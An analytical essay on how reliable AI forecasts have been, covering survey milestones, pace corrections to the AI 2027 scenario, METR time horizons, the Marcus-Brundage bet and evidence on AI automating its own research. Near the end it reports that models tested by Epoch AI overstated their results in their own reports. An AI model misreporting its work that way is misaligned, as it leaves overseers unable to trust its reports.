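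Feedback on short-term questions doesn't necessarily improve long-term forecasts. Metaculus users compete mainly on events due within months or a year, and they have learned to forecast those well. But according to Alexander, their date for a fairly easy version of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared, rose again, and then dropped sharply in April 2022. If their forecast in mid-2023 was right, the one from three years earlier was off by 25 years. Many users attributed the 2022 drop to Google's PaLM model, although some of them said it had only confirmed a trend they already knew about.

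There is still a good argument for giving general forecasting skill some weight. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters did at 60 days. The questions covered many different subjects, and people who weigh evidence well in unfamiliar subjects presumably keep some of that ability when the subject is AI.

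However, 300 days is less than a year, so the study supports trusting superforecasters more on next year's events than on events in 2040. On AI benchmarks, they have had no advantage even over short periods. It seems reasonable to treat general forecasting skill as one consideration and to give more weight to a forecaster's record on similar questions over similar periods.

That kind of evidence is scarce, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. AI forecasters may help fill the gap. In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Developers can test such a system on past events by giving it only the information available beforehand, which they cannot do with a person. The test fails if the model learned the outcome in training, but otherwise it could show within weeks how well a forecasting method does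 over several years.

### Dividing by the pace

A pace multiplier corrects a schedule when events so far have arrived faster or slower than it predicted:

New date = start + (predicted date − start) ÷ multiplier

With a multiplier of 0.5, an event predicted for two years after the start moves to four years after it. *AI 2027* is a convenient example because its authors have measured its pace twice, at 65% and then at 70% to 90%. In its final stage, which they call takeoff, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project measures from April 2025, or 2025.25 as a decimal, and puts the start of takeoff at the beginning of 2027, slightly before the scenario's superhuman coder appears. At 65% of the predicted pace, the start of takeoff moves to:

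2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ 0.65 = 2027.94, or December 2027

The end of takeoff, originally the end of 2027, moves to mid-2029 by the same method.

| Multiplier | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the scenario) | January 2027 | End of 2027 | 12 months |
| 0.9 | March 2027 | April 2028 | 13 months |
| 0.7 | October 2027 | March 2029 | 17 months |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 | 18 months |

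A small error in measuring the pace of progress shifts later forecast dates more than earlier ones. Reducing the pace multiplier from 0.9 to 0.65 delays the start of takeoff by nine months and the end by 14 months.

The formula also assumes that the pace will stay constant. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project thought it would probably slow down, because companies could not keep increasing their training compute and research staff at recent rates. They might run short of chips, investment, electricity or people to hire. When the group included slower growth in its model, its forecast for takeoff moved from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

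The effect could be much larger over a longer period. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, noted that computing power and METR's time horizons had both grown at steady rates since 2019. In their model, the two growth rates are proportional, so if computing power grew half as fast, a time horizon that had doubled every four months would double every eight. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing power, they estimated that AI would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

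Their result depends on the assumption that software alone won't cause runaway progress. If AI systems can do enough of the research, progress could speed up even while computing power grows more slowly. Evidence for such a speed-up grew during 2026, and in November Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. A constant multiplier leaves out both this speed-up and the slower growth in computing power, so it is accurate only if the two effects happen to cancel out.

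The multiplier for *AI 2027* has changed considerably. According to the November estimate, AI was speeding up research as much after 19 months as it does after 24 months in the scenario. That implies a multiplier of about 1.3 on this one measure, twice February's overall figure of 0.65. The two figures measure different things, but anyone who had treated 0.65 as a permanent correction would have had to abandon it within a year.

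A multiplier suits a schedule of events better than a test score, which has a ceiling. In the first year, the best score on MATH rose 7.5 times as much as Hypermind's forecasters had predicted. They had predicted another 8.3 points for the second year, and multiplying that by 7.5 would have put the score at an impossible 113%. The score actually rose by 19.3 points, 2.3 times the forecast.

### Milestones that have not happened

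Another correction divides the actual wait for each milestone by the wait experts had forecast. If experts expected AI to do a task in ten years and it took five, the ratio is 0.5. A typical ratio below 1 means the forecasts were usually too late, and multiplying the waits in later forecasts by that ratio should correct them.

Calculating a typical ratio from only the milestones that AI has met makes progress look faster than it was. Suppose that perfectly calibrated forecasters give a median forecast of ten years for each of 20 tasks. After ten years, about ten of the tasks are done, and all of those took less time than forecast. Someone who grades only the finished tasks will conclude that the forecasters were too cautious, although they made no systematic error. The other ten tasks will have ratios above 1, but nobody can calculate them until the tasks are done, a problem that statisticians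 call censoring.

Censoring makes a large difference to the 2016 list. The next table uses the median dates from people who named a date and measures waits from mid-2016 to December 2026.

| Grading | Typical ratio, met milestones only | Typical ratio, all 32 milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (10 met) | About 0.65 | At least about 1 |
| Lenient (23 met) | About 0.7 | About 0.9 |

Judging only by the milestones already met, AI seems to have taken about two-thirds of the time experts expected. For each unmet milestone, the time elapsed so far gives a minimum for the ratio of actual to expected time. Experts expected robots to fold laundry within 5.5 years, and 10.5 years have passed, so that ratio is at least 1.9. The minimum for the best-seller milestone is only 0.35, because the median forecast was 30 years. These minimums are enough to show that the typical ratio for the whole list is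 close to 1 or above it.

The median is useful here because it often doesn't depend on exactly how late the last milestones will be. A single task that takes a century could greatly change the average. Under strict grading, even the middle milestone has not happened yet, so the record gives only a lower limit on the median.

If experts forecast that a task will take ten years, applying the ratio from met milestones alone would shorten that to about 6.5 or seven years, while applying the ratio from the full list under lenient grading would shorten it to about nine. Leaving out the unmet milestones would therefore make the predicted date at least two years too early. Every list of AI achievements that arrived ahead of schedule has the same problem, because it omits the late ones.

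### How much 32 milestones can tell

The outcomes of the thirty-two forecasts are not independent, which makes them less useful as a sample, because one general model can resolve many of them at once. ChatGPT met several of the 2016 language milestones. If OpenAI had released it three years later, all of those forecasts would have looked worse.

Survey statisticians have a standard way to allow for this. Suppose there are n outcomes, each equally uncertain, and every pair has the same correlation r, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always go together. The variance of their average (a measure of how much it would change by luck) is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be for independent outcomes. The n outcomes therefore carry as much information about the average as this number of independent ones:

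Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.3, 32 milestones provide about as much information as 3 independent ones (32 ÷ (1 + 31 × 0.3) = 32 ÷ 10.3 ≈ 3). The 0.3 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the correlation, but even a much weaker correlation removes most of the information.

| Assumed correlation | 32 milestones are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 |
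| 0.5 | 1.9 |

Adding more milestones to the list provides little extra information. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, even 1,000 milestones would provide only as much information as 3.3 independent ones. Questions from areas where success and failure have different causes add more. For example, someone who has already graded ten language tasks would learn more from a question about household robots than from an eleventh language task.

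Correlation also makes the ten-year total much less informative. People who named dates expected 18 milestones to be reached. A correlation of 0.3 widens the margin around that forecast from about five to about 15, so a well-calibrated panel could see anything from three milestones to all 32 reached. The strict total of 10 and the lenient total of 23 are therefore both unsurprising.

The same reasoning weakens the case against the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament but doesn't remove it. They gave the four AI outcomes an average chance of 9.7%. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated group giving chances that low would very rarely see all four outcomes happen. If a single cause decided all four, they would all happen about one time in ten. The experts' average of 24.6% would then be unremarkable, since it implies about one time in four.

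Different forecasting methods can have correlated errors too. In August 2026 Kokotajlo found that methods based on time horizons, programming speed-ups and revenue gave similar dates for automated coding, as did rescaling *AI 2027*. He took this agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the numbers for each method, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. If the errors of three methods have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the three together provide little more evidence than one.

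Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument about the whole field. They find the move towards earlier dates more convincing because it appears in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. These sources use different methods, but their forecasters all saw the same new AI systems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked from separate information.

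### When to shift a forecast and when to widen it

Shifting a forecast moves all its dates earlier or later, while widening it spreads the probability over more dates. A shift makes sense when the same kind of forecaster has made the same kind of error several times, for at least partly separate reasons. Forecasts of AI's scores on mathematics tests come closest to meeting this standard. Different groups' forecasts were too low in 2021, 2022 and 2025, and not all for the same reason. Executives' forecasts for driverless cars are a good case for a shift to later dates.

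The 2016 milestones do not justify shifting all the experts' forecasts by the same amount. AI matched the best Putnam entrants about 25 years before the median forecast date, but it is still not known to have folded laundry to the required standard, more than five years after the median date for that task. Moving every date earlier would therefore improve the mathematics forecasts and make the robot forecasts worse. Correcting each field separately would fit better, but the list has only two mathematics tasks and three robot tasks, so each correction would rest on very little evidence.

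When evidence about past errors is limited, partly correcting a forecast is safer than fully correcting it. Suppose past progress was twice as fast as a panel predicted, but only a few independent results support that figure. A full correction would shorten a four-year forecast to two years. Half the correction, measured as a ratio, would divide the forecast by the square root of 2 (about 1.4), giving about 2.8 years. No formula determines the exact size of the correction, but it should be smaller when past errors had fewer separate causes.

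Widening the forecasts is the better correction when forecasters have been overconfident in both directions. Of the nine tasks that the 2016 panel gave a 90% chance of being achieved by dates that have now passed, only five were achieved in time, even under lenient grading. If such tasks succeed five times in nine, a forecaster who keeps saying 90% can expect a Brier score of 0.37. Saying 70% instead would improve the expected score to 0.27 without any new information about AI.

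Narrow ranges are common among people who follow AI closely. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to forecast the state of AI in 2027. For one question, they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the best AI system's ranking in a programming contest. They could have answered 0% to 100%, but most gave much narrower ranges. At most half of all the ranges can contain the result, whatever it turns out to be (Carlini, 2025). Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, among both those who expected fast progress and those who expected slow progress.

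Widening a forecast's range can also move its median later, because an event that hasn't happened yet can come much later than expected but not earlier than today. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project widened his forecast in August 2026. His model gave a 70% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought that was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which raised the chance of a date after January 2035 from about 10% to 20%.

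Someone who wants to be less confident without expecting slower progress therefore also has to give more probability to the next few months. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much remains to be done. It made sense for the school essay, which the 2022 panel put three years away and AI managed within about a year. It makes less sense for a robot that must assemble any LEGO set, because the best public demonstrations have built only small designs.

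## The forecasts that fall due in 2027

Forecasters have made very different predictions for 2027, from driverless trucks to AI that could replace every researcher at an AI company. A few have already come true. Most of the others can be checked by the end of next year, but there is no agreed test for the most important one.

### What the surveys put in 2027

Truck driving has the earliest median date of the four occupations in the 2016 survey, with the pooled answers giving even odds that it would be fully automatable by 2027. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption," and defined an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

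Driverless freight began on a small scale. In spring 2025 Aurora started hauling goods between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. Another company, Kodiak, had already supplied driverless trucks for private roads in the Texas oilfields. Services like these cover fixed routes, and people still do the loading, the inspections and much of the driving in towns. Unless "truck driver" means only the highway part of the job, the milestone will probably not be met by the median date. That alone would not show that the researchers were badly wrong, because they thought a later date was as likely as an earlier one.

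Sixteen of the 2022 survey's 32 milestones have a median forecast of mid-2027, because respondents so often answered "five years". If the panel was well calibrated, about eight of these should be met by then. The 16 include winning at poker, which AI had already done, and folding laundry to a shop employee's standard, which no robot is known to have done yet. Under lenient grading, AI has already met 23 of the 32 milestones, which must include at least seven of the 16. Under strict grading, it has met ten of the 32, so the panel could still turn out too optimistic.

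In 2023, respondents put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 at 10%, provided that science continued without major disruption. The chance now looks well below 10%, because HLMI includes physical tasks and robots still handle objects poorly. If HLMI doesn't arrive by 2027, the forecast will still have been reasonable, because events given a 10% chance should fail to happen about nine times in ten.

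### Forecasts that are already settled

Several forecasts for 2027 came true early, and in each case the forecasters had expected slower progress or been right to expect it fast.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| 90% chance that by March 2027 AI agents can do software tasks of eight hours or more, at least half the time | Up to 27 hours by November 2026 |
| Best FrontierMath score of 55% by the end of 2027 (LEAP's median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
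| 10% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 (LEAP's median expert) | Solved in September 2026 |
| 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027 (Todd) | Solved in September 2026 |

The first forecast is from Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences*, which names METR's evaluations as the main test. The essay also asks whether AI will be able to make a complete, high-quality video game from a single prompt by the end of 2027, which is still an open question.

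As with the 2016 milestones, a list of the forecasts that have already come true makes forecasters look more cautious than they were, because nobody can count the rest as failures until the end of 2027.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, whose one-year forecasts from 2017 leaned towards optimism, about ten tasks for AI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. If AI systems can perform at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide, but it has not yet ruled on any of the tasks, so the right-hand column gives only the nearest public evidence.

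| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a new film, follow its twists and humour, and summarise it accurately without spoilers | Probably close; no formal test known |
| Read a new novel and answer questions about plot and motives that go beyond the literal text | Probably met |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Probably close; no formal test known |
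| Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Open; DeepMind's SIMA 2 came closest in 2025 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open; lawyers have repeatedly filed AI-written briefs with invented cases |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Length is no obstacle now; "bug-free" may be |
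| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | No known case |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | No known case |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | The Navier–Stokes solution is a candidate, if mathematics counts |
| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably close; AI already writes long proofs of its own in Lean |

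Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, AI must complete all eight of the others, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. Even if each of those eight had an independent 90% chance of success, he would then win only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). His odds are better than that calculation implies because the tasks are not independent, and one very capable model could do most of them. But he has staked ten times as much as Marcus, so he needs at least a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

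In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. But forecasters on the same site gave some of the individual tasks high odds of being done by 2030, with 99% for the novel task and 90% for the proof task. A reader commenting under Marcus and Brundage's announcement of the bet expected AI to be much smarter than an average person by 2027, but told Marcus he had got a good deal because few people could write a Pulitzer-calibre book.

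Marcus remains the favourite, more because of how the two men worded the tasks than because AI is progressing slowly. A strict judge could cite words such as "reliably", "arbitrary" and "Oscar-calibre" to rule that a task has not been done. *2025 in AI predictions* also records a narrower prediction by Marcus, that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The bet is easier for AI to meet because different systems can do different tasks.

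### Other predictions by individuals

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A major city reserves a sizeable area for driverless cars, not before 2027 but by 2031 (Brooks) | The first date has almost certainly held; the second is in doubt |
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning appears between 2023 and 2027 (Brooks) | He counts language models, which are deep learning |
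| AI does anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 (Musk) | Open; his similar forecast for the end of 2025 failed |
| People broadly accept that language models are reaching a plateau | Very unlikely |
| AI can beat a wide variety of video games it hasn't played before | Open |

The last two forecasts come from a sceptic's list, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, and both describe the end of that year. The list also predicts that AI will still be unable to write clever prose or produce great business ideas. It forecasts real progress in agents, including longer unsupervised work on well-specified tasks, and describes this as compatible with a plateau in general intelligence. The prediction about games is close to one of the tasks in Marcus's bet, so the sceptic and Brundage both expect AI to manage it.

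Carlini's readers also made forecasts for 2027. Their 90% ranges for the programming contest were so narrow that at least half of them will miss, whatever the result, compared with about 10% for a well-calibrated group.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has changed both the events it forecasts and their dates. *AI 2027* forecast a superhuman coder in March 2027. Its *Takeoff Forecast* defines this as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The group later switched to the "automated coder", a milestone reached when such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Its newest milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, is reached when a company would choose AI researchers with no humans over a team of the world's best human researchers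 with no AI.

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion, 2027 | – |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion, 2028 | Superhuman coder, 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder, late 2029 | Automated coder, early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, mid-2028 | Automated coder, mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, about the end of 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher, about 2030 |
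| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher, 2027 |

In an intelligence explosion, AI improves itself so quickly that it soon far exceeds human ability. By the time the AI 2027 scenario appeared, Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for one a year later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. At the end of 2025 the group moved its dates later again, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group's new model put superintelligence in 2034.

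The dates then moved earlier again, and in April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave two main reasons. METR's revised tests measured faster growth in time horizons, so Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

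The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR reported on Anthropic's research. Lifland and colleagues all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of that year. They reached the forecast for the AI researcher in several ways, and the main ones are below.

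| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste (judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing) | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic says AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's speed-up of research for each point on a capability index | July to December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
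| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

The last method gives later dates if the runs must also match a much smaller speed-up in May 2026. The methods' agreement is weaker support than it looks, because most of them depend on Anthropic's internal figures or METR's reading of them.

The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development, though its authors call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments or companies did slow development in 2027, nobody could tell whether the forecast would otherwise have been right.

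Kokotajlo spent more than a year moving his dates later, then moved them earlier by a similar amount within another year. Swings this large mean that the current date could easily change again, even though it is reasonable to revise a forecast when evidence arrives. Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with the direction of the latest change, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no slowdown and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

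Some people warned of disasters in the same period. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that, within six months, a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. The magazine calls this view an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes. Nobody can score this forecast in May 2027, because "reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%.

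### 2027 and 2050

LEAP's experts seem to disagree with the AI Futures Project by more than 20 years about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The LEAP experts' median date is 2050, but that date is subject to two conditions.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked in spring 2026 for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

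- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. The institute then asked for a year, assuming it would happen. The answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

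Differences in definition probably explain only part of the gap. A superhuman AI researcher has to master one field, while LEAP's AGI has to master every office job, so some delay between the two is expected. But the AI Futures Project also gave a 35% to 65% chance that a system would beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. That is a higher standard of ability than LEAP's, so on ability alone, LEAP's milestone should come first.

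The other terms could make LEAP's date later. A company might keep its best system private or too expensive, and a majority of the panel might take a year or two to accept what had happened. LEAP's experts also had to allow for wars, regulation and pauses, whereas the AI Futures Project set deliberate slowdowns aside. Together these differences might explain several years, but they can't plausibly explain the gap between a 20% chance by 2039 and a 35% chance by 2027. Most of that gap is a disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

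LEAP's survey closed in May 2026, so its forecasts don't take into account the Navier–Stokes solution or METR's report on Anthropic, which both came later. The panel's short-term forecasts for mathematics, programming and time horizons have mostly been too low, which is a good reason to expect its AGI date to move earlier, though we can't infer how far. A panel that underestimated next year's test scores could still be right that the last few occupations will take decades.

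### Carrying the time horizon to December 2027

METR's time horizon is the usual starting point for simple forecasts about 2027. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. From 20 November 2026 to the end of December 2027 is about 13.4 months, or 3.7 doublings:

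27 × 2^3.7 ≈ 350 hours

That is about two months of full-time work. A slower rate also has support. METR's original paper, by Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate there is time for 1.9 doublings:

27 × 2^1.9 ≈ 100 hours

This is two and a half working weeks. The 2025 essay *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projected a horizon of 167 hours, or a month's work, by the end of 2027 if horizons kept doubling every four months. From the November figure, models would reach that level in September 2027 at the faster rate and in June 2028 at the slower one.

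*METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It put recent growth in horizons at tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and attributed much of the difference to reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from their successes. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budgets do. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

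Neither projection means that AI will be able to do most people's jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several reasons. The tasks are self-contained, come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have success criteria that a program can check. The human completion times come from skilled people who are new to the problem, such as a freelancer or a new hire, and someone who knows the project would often be much faster. AI scores also drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test.

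A 50% success rate is also far from reliable. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In April Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need a horizon of a year at 80% reliability. A working year is about 2,000 hours, and at the faster rate even the 50% horizon wouldn't reach 2,000 hours until October 2028. The time-horizon trend alone therefore doesn't support an automated coder in 2027. The AI Futures Project gets earlier dates by assuming that AI will speed up its own development, or by using different measures.

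The starting point is uncertain as well. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, as much growth as the faster projection implies between now and the end of 2027. METR has since added longer tasks, which should narrow the range.

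### Horizons on real work

OpenAI and Google have published figures for the tasks their own researchers give to AI, and the time horizons on these tasks are much shorter than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that by October the company's agents were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon on this work is therefore two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure.

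The gap is wider at 80% reliability. The futurist Ramez Naam calculated 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The OpenAI figure includes an allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Forecasts based on METR's tests and a general capability index are 33 times as high for OpenAI and 41 times as high for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

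These figures more closely measure what matters for automating research, but they may understate progress because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may choose harder ones as the models improve. Growth is still clear at lower success rates. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so the horizon at that level of success had more than doubled in seven months.

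If the horizon on real work is a tenth of the horizon on METR's tests, and both double every 3.6 months, real work is only a year behind. If the horizon on real work grows more slowly, as Naam believes, the gap will keep widening. At the end of 2027, OpenAI's own figures will probably be a better guide than METR's tests to which of these is happening.

### Can AI do the research itself?

The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 depends mainly on METR's investigation of Anthropic, for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Their central finding was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Human researchers at Anthropic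 still directed the work and used AI mostly as an assistant.

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR also warned that the company's index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster. Staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

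Part of the speed-up may have other causes. Naam notes that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for some of this period, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Still, the result surprised people who study the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

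A controlled experiment also points to large gains on well-defined work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour progress in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Both groups used AI, so the gain over working without it could be larger. But the pilot covered a single task with a clear measure of success, and participants did not have to choose which script to improve.

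Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company's own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work.

AI does much worse when it has to supply the idea. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their reports also overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

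This test is hard and perhaps unfair, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and most capable human researchers with the same budget would probably not have found it either. Still, a superhuman AI researcher would regularly have to do something close to this. The overstated reports may matter as much as the low scores, because a company can't hand over its research to systems whose results people have to check.

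METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. OpenAI reported uneven results even for routine work. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

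The main disagreement is whether these weaknesses will be overcome, as earlier ones were. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize Problem. He argues that much of the progress in both fields comes from applying known ideas with extraordinary persistence. The argument is hard to dismiss because forecasters who thought mathematics needed a kind of insight that AI lacked were badly wrong.

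However, the comparison is limited because a computer can check a proof in minutes, whereas testing a new training method can take weeks and a lot of computing power. Even perfect automation might not cause runaway progress if each improvement is harder to find than the last. In September, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from better AI to faster research would need to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

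The evidence that AI will speed up research by a large and growing amount in 2027 is much stronger than the evidence that it will replace every human researcher. Complete replacement requires AI to do even the parts of the job it is worst at, and forecasts that whole occupations would disappear, such as radiologists and drivers, have often been too early. That precedent deserves only moderate weight, because research on a computer has fewer obstacles than medicine or driving. The evidence fits a somewhat less than even chance of complete replacement in 2027, close to Mowshowitz's estimate, better than it fits "likely".

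The forecast will be hard to grade because its definition depends on whether a company would give up its researchers or its AI if it had to choose, and no company will have to. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep all their researchers after AI had overtaken them, or announce the milestone early. A test like Epoch AI's would give a clearer answer by December 2027 if it were repeated on several methods too new to be in the models' training data.
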